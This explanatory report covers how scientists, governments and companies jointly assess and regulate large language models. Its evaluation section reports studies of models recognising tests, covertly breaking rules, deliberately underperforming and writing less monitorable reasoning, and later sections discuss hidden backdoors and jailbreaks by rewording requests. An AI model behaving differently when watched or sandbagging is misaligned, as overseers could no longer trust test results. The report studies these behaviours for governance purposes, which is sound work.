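# How science, government and industry jointly understand and regulate large language models

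## What governing language models requires, and who can supply it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text, mostly from the web, to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions, write code and take actions, in part by rewarding answers that people prefer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Laws define this class differently, often by the amount of computation used to train the model. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as browsing, running code or filling in forms, over many steps with little supervision. An open-weight model is one whose developer has released its trained parameters (the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour) for anyone to download, and so cannot withdraw it or ban a user.

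Governing language models involves three tasks that scientists, governments and companies cannot do well separately. The first is to state a position on what researchers know, so that ministers and judges need not choose between rival experts. Academics have struggled to do this by themselves. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 18 unsolved problems by 42 researchers, acknowledges that disagreement about risks and remedies left the academic community "unable to speak with one voice". The second task is to decide what research deserves public money and what the law should require. The third is to stop people from using models to run frauds or break into computers. A legislature can forbid those uses, but a skilled user can hide behind anonymising tools, and the developer is usually better placed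 than the police to notice. When an open-weight model runs on a user's own machine, however, the developer cannot see how it is used either.

### Six components of capacity

Institutional capacity is what an institution needs to do these tasks, and it has six components. Access is the ability to examine and test a model, ideally before release and with a view of its inner workings. Expertise means having people who can design tests and interpret the results. Resources are the money to employ those people and the computing power to run their tests. Authority is the legal power to demand information, forbid practices and punish violations. Independence means having no stake in the findings. Speed is the ability to act before a newer model replaces the one being examined.

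| | Companies | Governments | Independent scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Full, to their own models | Whatever law or agreement secures | Mostly public products and open weights |
| Expertise | The largest share | Scarce | Strong, but divided about risk |
| Money and computing power | Ample | Public budgets; pay well below industry's | Little, and often from industry |
| Authority | Only over their own products and users | Full, within their borders | None |
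| Independence | Lacking: they judge their own products | Real, but open to capture | Real, but weakened by industry funding |
| Speed | High | Low | Mixed: evidence on harm takes time |

Rough figures suggest that few Americans with new doctorates in AI join the government. In *Position*, a 2024 paper on the technical needs of AI governance, Reuel, Soder and colleagues cite 2017 figures showing that over 65 per cent went to the private sector, more than 25 per cent stayed in academia, and fewer than 1 per cent joined the government. The government's share was still under 1 per cent in 2022, according to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, who are lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford. The scientists' independence is also open to some doubt. Anwar and colleagues report that a large majority of AI researchers take or have taken money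 from big technology companies, and they expect the cost of LLM research to make researchers more dependent on that money.

### Pacing, evidence and capture

Three difficulties recur whenever institutions try to pool their resources. One is the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. For example, ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, after the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021 but before the Council of the EU gave its final approval in May 2024. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (Goanta, Aletras and colleagues, 2023) connects this problem to the Collingridge dilemma, an older idea from regulation studies, in which regulators hesitate over a new technology because they know little about it, and by the time they know more, the technology may have changed and made their rules obsolete.

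The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting early on weak evidence, which risks a bad rule, and waiting for better evidence, which risks harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term, and *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) applies it to public bodies. In 2023, for example, MIT students reportedly needed only an hour with chatbots to get the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on making them. American lawmakers had to decide whether this one unpublished classroom exercise justified restricting the models.

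Guha and colleagues compared the chatbots' answers with Wikipedia's, found the pointers substantially similar, and concluded that nobody yet knew how much danger the models added. That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2023, but it is now dated. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement in which an international group of experts warned that the models' growing skill at tasks such as pathogen design was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. A government that waited for better evidence got it only after the models had improved.

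Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to favour the interests of the industry it oversees. A licensing rule would be an example if the largest developers had advised on its standards and only they could afford to meet them. Goanta and colleagues extend the idea to include capture by prominent academics. In 2023 they feared that governments were reacting to the loudest voices in a polarised public debate, who might not represent the "silent majority" of researchers in the field.

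### The argument for joint capacity

*Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, written by the scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus in May 2023, calls for an International Agency for AI. The agency would be "global, neutral, non-profit" and would look for both technical and legal solutions, with guidance and buy-in from governments, large technology companies, universities and society at large. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google and begun to speak freely about the dangers of AI, suggested a similar remedy. He told the *New York Times* that the best hope was for the world's leading scientists to work together on ways to control the technology. Marcus was struck by the similarity because he and Hinton disagreed about a great deal, including whether neural networks understand anything.

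The essay is more a call to action than a design. Marcus ends it by asking philanthropists for help, and he doesn't say what powers the agency would have or why a company would show it anything. Of the six components, he proposed to pool expertise and independence, but relied on goodwill for authority and access.

In section 4.5.2 of *Foundational Challenges* (2024), Anwar and colleagues argue that government regulation has a legitimacy and authority that no other institution can match, but that agencies may lack the staff and knowledge to use it in time, as had already happened with data protection law. A legislature could create a new body modelled on the US drug regulator, or give existing regulators stronger powers, such as subpoenas for investigating algorithms. Governments could also buy what they lack by contracting with private firms, or set up "regulatory markets", in which private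 regulators provide the oversight.

The paper expresses caution about outsourcing regulation to private firms. Such firms might move faster than agencies and could apply one standard across several countries. But they may have a financial interest in the industry, and outsourcing to them may bypass the procedures that protect public agencies from capture. The paper therefore calls for research on which forms of outsourcing are effective, and on how to attract talented people to public-sector jobs when AI companies pay so much more. Whoever writes the standards also depends on developers to share what they know, because most of the knowledge about sound ways to develop an LLM is, in the paper's words, "locked within AI companies".

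That year, Reuel and colleagues compared what laws and policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China presupposed with what researchers could do. The AI Act obliges a developer to notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), but nobody had a way to verify that a large training run was under way. The Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them by standardised protocols, but for many kinds of risk no evaluation existed, and there are also doubts about what any test can establish. Reuel and colleagues called for researchers to build the missing tools and for more researchers to work in or alongside government.

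Aviation shows how oversight can fail when a regulator lacks technical expertise. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand MCAS, the flight-control software later implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. The software passed as low-risk and escaped closer scrutiny. Tight resources and pressure from industry also contributed. Still, the agency had all the authority it needed, and this did not make up for its limited understanding of what it was approving.

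### What agencies can know

Guha and colleagues doubted that a government with so little information could make four popular proposals work: public disclosure, registration with the government, licensing, and audits. Even disclosure, which looks the easiest because an agency can demand everything "relevant" or "material" and leave the company to collect it, is useful only if the agency knows what to ask for. That is hard when it cannot see what companies are building. The agency also needs auditors or whistleblowers to check the answers.

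US federal agencies have struggled to list the AI systems they run themselves, which suggests they are poorly placed to verify a developer's account of a frontier model. A 2020 executive order told agencies to publish inventories of their uses of AI. At most half of the agencies known to use AI did so, and Customs and Border Protection refused to classify its facial scanning as AI. An earlier inventory had taken a team of about 30 Stanford students more than a year.

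This is a strong objection to rules that assume a knowledgeable regulator, but a much weaker one to joint arrangements like those the Stanford essay proposes. Guha and colleagues recommend incident reporting, in which developers and others tell the government when something goes wrong, because regulators can start it with little technical capacity and the reports show them where to look. They also recommend third-party audits under a public supervisor, which would let the government check companies' claims without hiring a large technical staff.

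Anwar and colleagues accept that the science is immature, but point out that regulation has tended to move more slowly than AI, so governments have to develop and test proposals with the understanding they have. Xavier proposes setting triggers in advance, so that stricter controls would start automatically if a model showed a certain capability or incidents followed a certain pattern. Officials would review the whole scheme every quarter or half-year. Xavier has not tested the scheme, and it still depends on someone being able to tell when a trigger has been met.

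Some obstacles would remain no matter how much expertise agencies had. To check a system for bias, an agency needs demographic data that privacy law discourages it from collecting, so even a better-staffed agency would have to choose between protecting privacy and checking for bias. When the president ordered US agencies to assess racial equity, 21 of 25 reported data problems.

### Working with the industry it regulates

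An agency that knows too little can learn from the companies, but doing so risks capture. Most AI rules rely on technical standards, and the bodies that write them depend mainly on contributors from the industry concerned. Reuel and colleagues see little harm in this when everyone wants the same thing, such as electronic devices that work together. The risk is greater when a standard determines what a developer must do to obey the law, because each clause then affects the developer's profits. Guha and colleagues saw the starkest risk in licensing, which Microsoft and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had both called for in 2023.

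Marcus wanted independent scientists to be present when government leaders meet company leaders. In remarks that GeekWire reported in 2024, he complained that they are often absent and that the result is "the big companies regulating themselves". Scientists would help only to the extent that they are independent, and their funding makes that uncertain. Anwar and colleagues suggest that governments could use their influence over computing power to strengthen academic research, which would make scientists less dependent on companies.

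Guha and colleagues put more trust in rules about money. Other industries pay auditors from a common pool, so that no auditor depends on the firm it inspects for income, or restrict auditors from selling that firm other services. As an example of supervision, Guha and colleagues cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of US accounting firms. Academic studies found that its inspections improved audits, yet the board expected to find deficiencies in 40 per cent of the audits it reviewed in 2022. Such safeguards seem to reduce the problem without ending it. Keeping the companies at a distance also leaves the agency with the lack of knowledge that Guha and colleagues described.

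### Measuring readiness in 2026

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, tries to measure how much capacity governments now have. Researchers at Chinese institutions and staff of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, wrote it as part of the conference's AI safety programme. The programme's leaders are Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who also advised on *Foundational Challenges*.

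The framework covers 24 countries and uses public information up to 31 August 2026. Its 22 indicators are grouped into six dimensions: institutions; technical safety and evaluation; verification and compliance; monitoring and response; accountability; and international coordination. The assessors place each country in one of five tiers on each indicator and count the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

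Countries did best on the parts of governance that need officials and legal texts. About two-thirds had stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than half had them for laws and policies. Fewer than 40 per cent had them for adversarial testing, in which specialists try to make a system fail. About a quarter had them for incident reporting, which Guha and colleagues had thought easy to start, and about a fifth for controlling risks at deployment. Wealth explains some of the differences between countries. The 13 high-income countries were well ahead of the other 11, though countries with similar total scores often had different strengths.

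The World Internet Conference warns against reading the results as a ranking. The scores record only arrangements described in public documents, so a country could score well for a good law that its regulator doesn't enforce, or badly because it tests models in secret. The framework also doesn't cover regulatory capture, since none of its 22 indicators measures a regulator's independence from the industry it oversees. The report's contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei.

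## What researchers can and cannot say about how a model behaves

An official who obtained a frontier model's complete code and parameters still wouldn't know how it would behave. A programmer writes the rules of ordinary software, so an inspector can open a tax program, find the line that sets the rate and know what it will charge. The code of a language model mostly describes how to multiply and add numbers. Its answers depend on billions of parameters whose values nobody chose. Training adjusted them in small steps that improved the output. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, published in October 2023, explains that researchers know the arithmetic of a trained network exactly, but not why it results in the behaviour they see. This makes it hard to diagnose failures, fix them or certify that a model is safe.

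When a developer trains a model to refuse requests for malicious software, the model learns something from many examples that makes it refuse similar requests, but no line of code forbids such software. The developer therefore has to find out whether the model also refuses a request in Welsh, or one split into ten innocent-looking questions. Evaluations test the model's behaviour from the outside, while interpretability research tries to explain it from the model's internal workings.

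### From a risk to a reported result

A regulator might want to know whether a model could help an unskilled criminal break into a company's network. The choice of which risk to test matters because nobody learns anything about the risks that testers leave out. Governments are already exploring language models for diplomatic and military analysis, but in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened nearly 80,000 research records, most of them titles and abstracts, and identified only 12 papers on evaluating AI for foreign policy. They also point to a lack of evaluations for rare but catastrophic failures.

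The testers then turn the risk into tasks they can score. To test whether a model can break into computers, they might build practice networks with known weaknesses and count a success each time the model retrieves a hidden file. Many other risks have no clear right answer to score against. In diplomacy, for instance, experts can disagree for years about whether a decision was right. Even a task with a clear answer can mislead if it was in the training data, because the model may be recalling the solution instead of working it out.

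A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, also stops showing which of the best models is more capable once they complete nearly all of it, because their scores bunch together near the top. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in early 2026. Its best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026) of METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for the model Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task suite had few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had guessed the human time instead of measuring it.

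The remedy is to write harder tests, which takes skilled people. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. One of the new tasks was to design an AI evaluation, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. For now, then, the supply of good tests depends on the same scarce experts whom governments find hard to hire. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), the METR team behind the update, say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

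With the tasks ready, the testers decide how much help to give the model: which instructions, which tools, how much time and how many attempts. Weak prompting makes a model look less able than it is. If a model breaks into the practice network in one attempt out of ten, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure. A criminal who tries 20 times has a chance of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent, of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Xavier, summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that models have recently improved a great deal through further training after the main run and extra computation at the time of use. A tester with a small budget may therefore miss an ability that a richer user would find, so a finding that a model "cannot" do something means only that it did not do it under the test conditions.

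The last step is to report what the score implies for real use, where a result can instead overstate the model's ability. The research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two topped Epoch's index of capabilities. Xavier draws a similar lesson for public bodies, since leading systems do well in difficult fields but still fail at some kinds of counting and spatial reasoning. A high score doesn't prove that a model will be reliable in a ministry's offices. An unreliable model can still cause harm, because a criminal needs only some attempts to succeed.

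### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts was to be an evaluation. The samples came from 61 datasets, some from public benchmarks and some from real use, including records of agents at work.

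The researchers scored these judgments by the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. People and models did better on agent tasks than on chats. The models were also much better than chance at identifying what a test was for.

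A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unasked, or act on it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research found evidence that some models do (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, and the rate of such actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent across 26 evaluations. But the model's written reasoning often referred to the possibility that it was in a test. Covert actions became less frequent when the researchers increased this awareness and more frequent when they reduced it. They could not rule out that the improvement came partly from the model recognising the tests.

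Those researchers could at least read the model's reasoning. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which sets out plans for Anthropic's interpretability team, written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a future model recognises a test and writes nothing about it, an evaluator who sees only text will have no sign that anything is wrong with the result.

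Evaluators can build tests from real transcripts, with the clutter and typing errors of ordinary use, so that models have a harder time recognizing them as tests. This may only help for a time, since models keep getting better at this. Looking inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test would be a more lasting solution, but few outsiders have the access this requires.

### What 300 clean trials establish

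Even a well-made test that the model doesn't recognise supports only a limited claim. Suppose a safeguard holds in 300 trials out of 300. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. At a somewhat higher rate, a clean record would be less likely still. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore close to 1 per cent. (A quick approximation is three divided by the number of trials.)

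The regulator can now say with 95% confidence that the safeguard fails at most about once in 100 uses. If people use the model a million times, that still allows about 10,000 failures. That many might be tolerable if the model gave bad restaurant tips, but not if it gave working instructions for an attack on a hospital. Showing that the safeguard fails at most once in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure, and someone would have to check the outcome of each.

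The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. But people who want to defeat a safeguard look for requests that work, repeat them and share them, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 under ordinary requests could become close to 100 per cent for someone who knows the right wording. Three hundred trials are more than enough to expose a safeguard that fails one time in ten, but they can't show that a failure is rare enough to ignore when the model is very widely used or the harm is very great.

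### The dispute over single neurons

Unlike trials, interpretability could in principle show what a model would do in situations that nobody has tried. A public dispute began in late 2026 over how close researchers are to this.

The dispute concerns neurons, the small units that make up part of a network. A neuron combines the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation. It then adds a fixed pattern to the model's running calculation, in proportion to that activation. If each neuron stood for one idea, researchers could learn a lot from seeing which ones were active. But they found early on that some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image-recognition model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons to give each idea its own uses the same neurons for unrelated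 ideas. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate models that approximate the original using units that are easier to interpret.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that this view, which he had helped to establish, was a misreading. He attributes most of the apparent muddle to neurons that extend an idea step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated. The neuron for cats and cars seems to have responded to a V shape found in both.

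In an essay, Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B separately, and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of them have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two studies used different models and tools, so part of the rise comes from better methods. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing".

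Other work gives the hypothesis some support. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's computations as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in one open model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. A second model, given short written descriptions of neurons, could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is a fairly easy test. They accept that some neurons mix unrelated ideas.

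In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", which is what these seemingly unrelated topics have in common. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, and researchers usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally stood for related concepts, so a researcher could still interpret them.

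The critics mostly dispute how much follows from this. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), again summarising MIT Technology Review, reports three of their views. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

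Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent may both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Someone could know what every component of a model does and still be unable to explain how the model works, because there are a great many components and they interact. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep active to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family needed a smaller share of their neurons, 21.5 per cent instead of 37.9, but the largest still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest for each word or word fragment. A bigger model may therefore be much more work to explain even if its parts are equally readable.

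Combinations can also behave unexpectedly. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, studied steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. Hewitt constructed one vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Two other vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt deliberately searched for such cases, and they concern patterns across many neurons, so they don't refute the findings about single neurons. But they show that correct labels for the parts may not predict what the parts do together. Cammarata also lists how much combinations matter as an open question.

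### What a regulator could do with the results

The most useful evidence for regulators comes from the companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which tested the use of neurons in safety work. One experiment concerned "unlearning", where a developer trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge. The usual evidence of success is a lower score on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had gone through unlearning on cybersecurity and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An evaluator who only asked questions could have passed those models, whereas inspecting their neurons would have given a regulator good reason to ask for more evidence.

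An auditor also used neurons to help find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, such as a backdoor triggered by a particular input. The auditor compares each neuron with its counterpart in the original model to see what changed. This method would suit a regulator whose country depends on modified open-weight models. After an accident, similar methods could help establish what a model was responding to when it acted. Lindsey says Anthropic's team has invested heavily in such investigations.

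The case for using neurons is weaker for routine monitoring. They were better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers built from labelled examples. A regulator who wants to catch harmful requests would do better with a classifier, even if no one can explain how it works.

A regulator also could not use any of these results to certify that a model has no dangerous behaviour, because an auditor who finds no backdoor may have missed one. Nobody can yet explain a model completely, so developers could not comply with a rule that required them to. Anthropic's team long aimed for a full account of how models work, but Lindsey reports that its priorities have shifted substantially towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

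The other obstacle is access, because all these methods need the model's parameters, which a public chat window doesn't provide. The published tests of neurons used open-weight models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a sympathetic reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) thinks at least some of the methods would work on the leading companies' models, but notes that outsiders cannot check this while the companies keep their designs secret.

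### How quickly the findings go out of date

Findings about one model soon become less relevant as newer models succeed it. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information's account of METR's November update, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress has been faster than informed forecasts predicted. In January 2026, Cotra expected that by the end of the year models would finish tasks that take a person about 24 hours, and gave roughly a one in five chance that the figure would pass 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought these forecasts were much too conservative.

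A 50 per cent horizon of a week means that the model fails half the time on tasks of that length, which is too often for most employers but may be acceptable to some criminals. The tasks are mainly in software, where a computer can often check the answer. Models did worse on METR's tasks that call for judgment, such as scoring philosophical arguments. Some doublings of the horizon are also harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

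The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their exact level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were off by as much as one person differs from another. Even an error that large would put a regulator's estimate of progress off by only a little over four months, because that is how long horizons take to grow by a factor of 2.3 at the current rate. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. This possible bias has not been tested, and it could change the doubling time as well.

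The cost of using models is falling as well. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if a government takes two years to make a rule, the same performance would cost 169 times less when the rule takes effect. The cost of particular abilities can fall even faster. Answering a question on a PhD-level science test, at 75 per cent accuracy, cost about 30 cents in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

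If task lengths also kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 100-fold in those two years, from a week of work to around two years of it. Either trend could slow down, so this is not a forecast, but it shows how the pacing problem affects a rule's content as well as its timing. A government might leave some misuse unregulated because only a rich organisation could afford it, then find when the rule takes effect that an individual can too. Rules that depend only on the computing power used in training have a related weakness. As Xavier points out, models now gain ability in other ways, so a model below the legal threshold may come to do what only models above it could do before.

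### The comparison with medicines

Governments already regulate products that nobody fully understands. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still disagree about how it works. Drug regulators ask for controlled trials showing that a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms, without requiring an explanation of how it works, and they collect reports of side effects once patients are taking it. By this reasoning, gaps in interpretability are no reason to delay regulation, and a body modelled on the US drug regulator, one of the options that Anwar and colleagues mention, could judge models by their outcomes. Hewitt similarly advises researchers to concentrate on strong evaluations and on whatever works best for control and monitoring, rather than rely on attractive theories about how networks represent ideas.

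The comparison holds well where a model has a defined job and its failures are frequent enough to count. A hospital can test a model for summarising patients' notes on a sample, compare the model's errors with those of hospital staff, and keep checking after it is in use, all without understanding what any of the model's neurons do.

Trials can also miss rare harms in medicine, which partly addresses the problem by collecting reports after approval. In 1999 the manufacturer of RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, withdrew it about a year after its American approval because it caused a bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. The trials before approval could not establish a harm that rare, but doctors' reports afterwards revealed it. Regulators of language models will likewise learn about rare failures mainly from use, if someone is required to report them.

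The comparison with drug trials is much weaker for general-purpose models. A regulator approves a drug for stated conditions at a stated dose, whereas people use the same model to write poems, give legal advice and run computer systems. Drug trials also don't have the problem of test recognition, because a drug has the same effect whether or not the patient is in a trial. People search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards and publish them, but patients don't look for ways to make a drug harmful. A drug's chemical composition stays the same for years, while a developer can change a model within a day of testing it.

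That last difference has one advantage. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a model on its own servers can correct the fault or switch the model off within hours, much faster than a manufacturer can recall a drug from pharmacies. Developers of open-weight models don't have this option.

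## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Two international groups of scientists now review the evidence on AI for governments. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which world leaders requested in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Both groups describe what researchers know and leave policy choices to governments.

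### Who writes the report and who can change it

The British government commissioned the report and still helps to run it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists a secretariat of nine staff from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government's model-testing body, and five from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. A separate team of more than 30 people wrote the report under Bengio, two lead writers and the chapter heads. Most work at universities, think tanks or research groups such as Epoch AI, and none lists an AI developer as an employer.

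Each supporting government nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which reviews the report, but governments do not choose its writers. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then combine the chapters into one draft and send it to the government nominees, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers for 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers use the comments "where appropriate". They have full discretion over the content, which no government or company can veto, and they answer to Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for the report.

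This arrangement protects the text from interference, but it makes disagreement among the scientists hard to see. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who expects it to spread slowly like earlier technologies. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any one contributor, including the chair. Where experts differ, the report describes the rival positions. On jobs, for example, it says that some economists expect new work to offset the losses, while others think that employment and wages could fall a lot. A minister reading this would not learn how many economists hold each view, or which of the report's own advisers do.

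### Findings of the 2026 edition

The second edition came out on 3 February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025. It describes recent progress with confidence. AI agents could by then reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Its outlook to 2030 is much less certain. Progress could stall, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically, and the edition presents four scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, without choosing between them.

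Bengio and colleagues are more confident about some questions of misuse than others. They state as fact that criminals and groups linked to states use AI in cyberattacks, and they cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. They call it "uncertain" whether attackers or defenders will gain more. On biological weapons, they report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices. They found it hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still stop novices.

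The findings on safeguards are also mixed. Tricking a model into giving harmful answers has become harder, but users still sometimes manage it by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Bengio and colleagues therefore favour several layers of protection, so that one may catch what another misses. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents explaining how they would manage the risks of more capable models. That was more than double the number of companies that had such frameworks before, according to *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, AAP's November 2025 announcement of an interim update. Nobody could be certain how well the frameworks worked in practice.

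The summary expresses confidence in ordinary words such as "uncertain" and "plausible", so readers have to guess the odds. It is more helpful about the type of evidence behind each risk. The evidence is robust for harms from AI-made images and text and for weaknesses in cybersecurity. For risks that depend on future abilities, the writers had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also found that good results in pre-release tests did not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model would be in the real world.

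### What government backing means

Twenty-nine countries nominated a reviewer for the 2026 edition, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries include Britain, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. The United States is not among them, although its Department of Commerce was listed in the 2025 edition. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the findings or did not want to take part in another international project.

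Backing the report commits a government to little. A government that nominates a reviewer has not accepted the findings, and under the disclaimer they need not represent its views. The American withdrawal therefore did not require any change to the text. But most of the leading developers are American companies, so the government with the most authority over them has not endorsed even the process the scientists used to reach their conclusions.

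### The UN panel

The UN panel grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that UN member states adopted in 2024. It has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them. The other co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Countries that nominate no one to Bengio's report can still have a scientist on the panel. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists members from Saint Kitts and Nevis, Senegal and the United States, among others.

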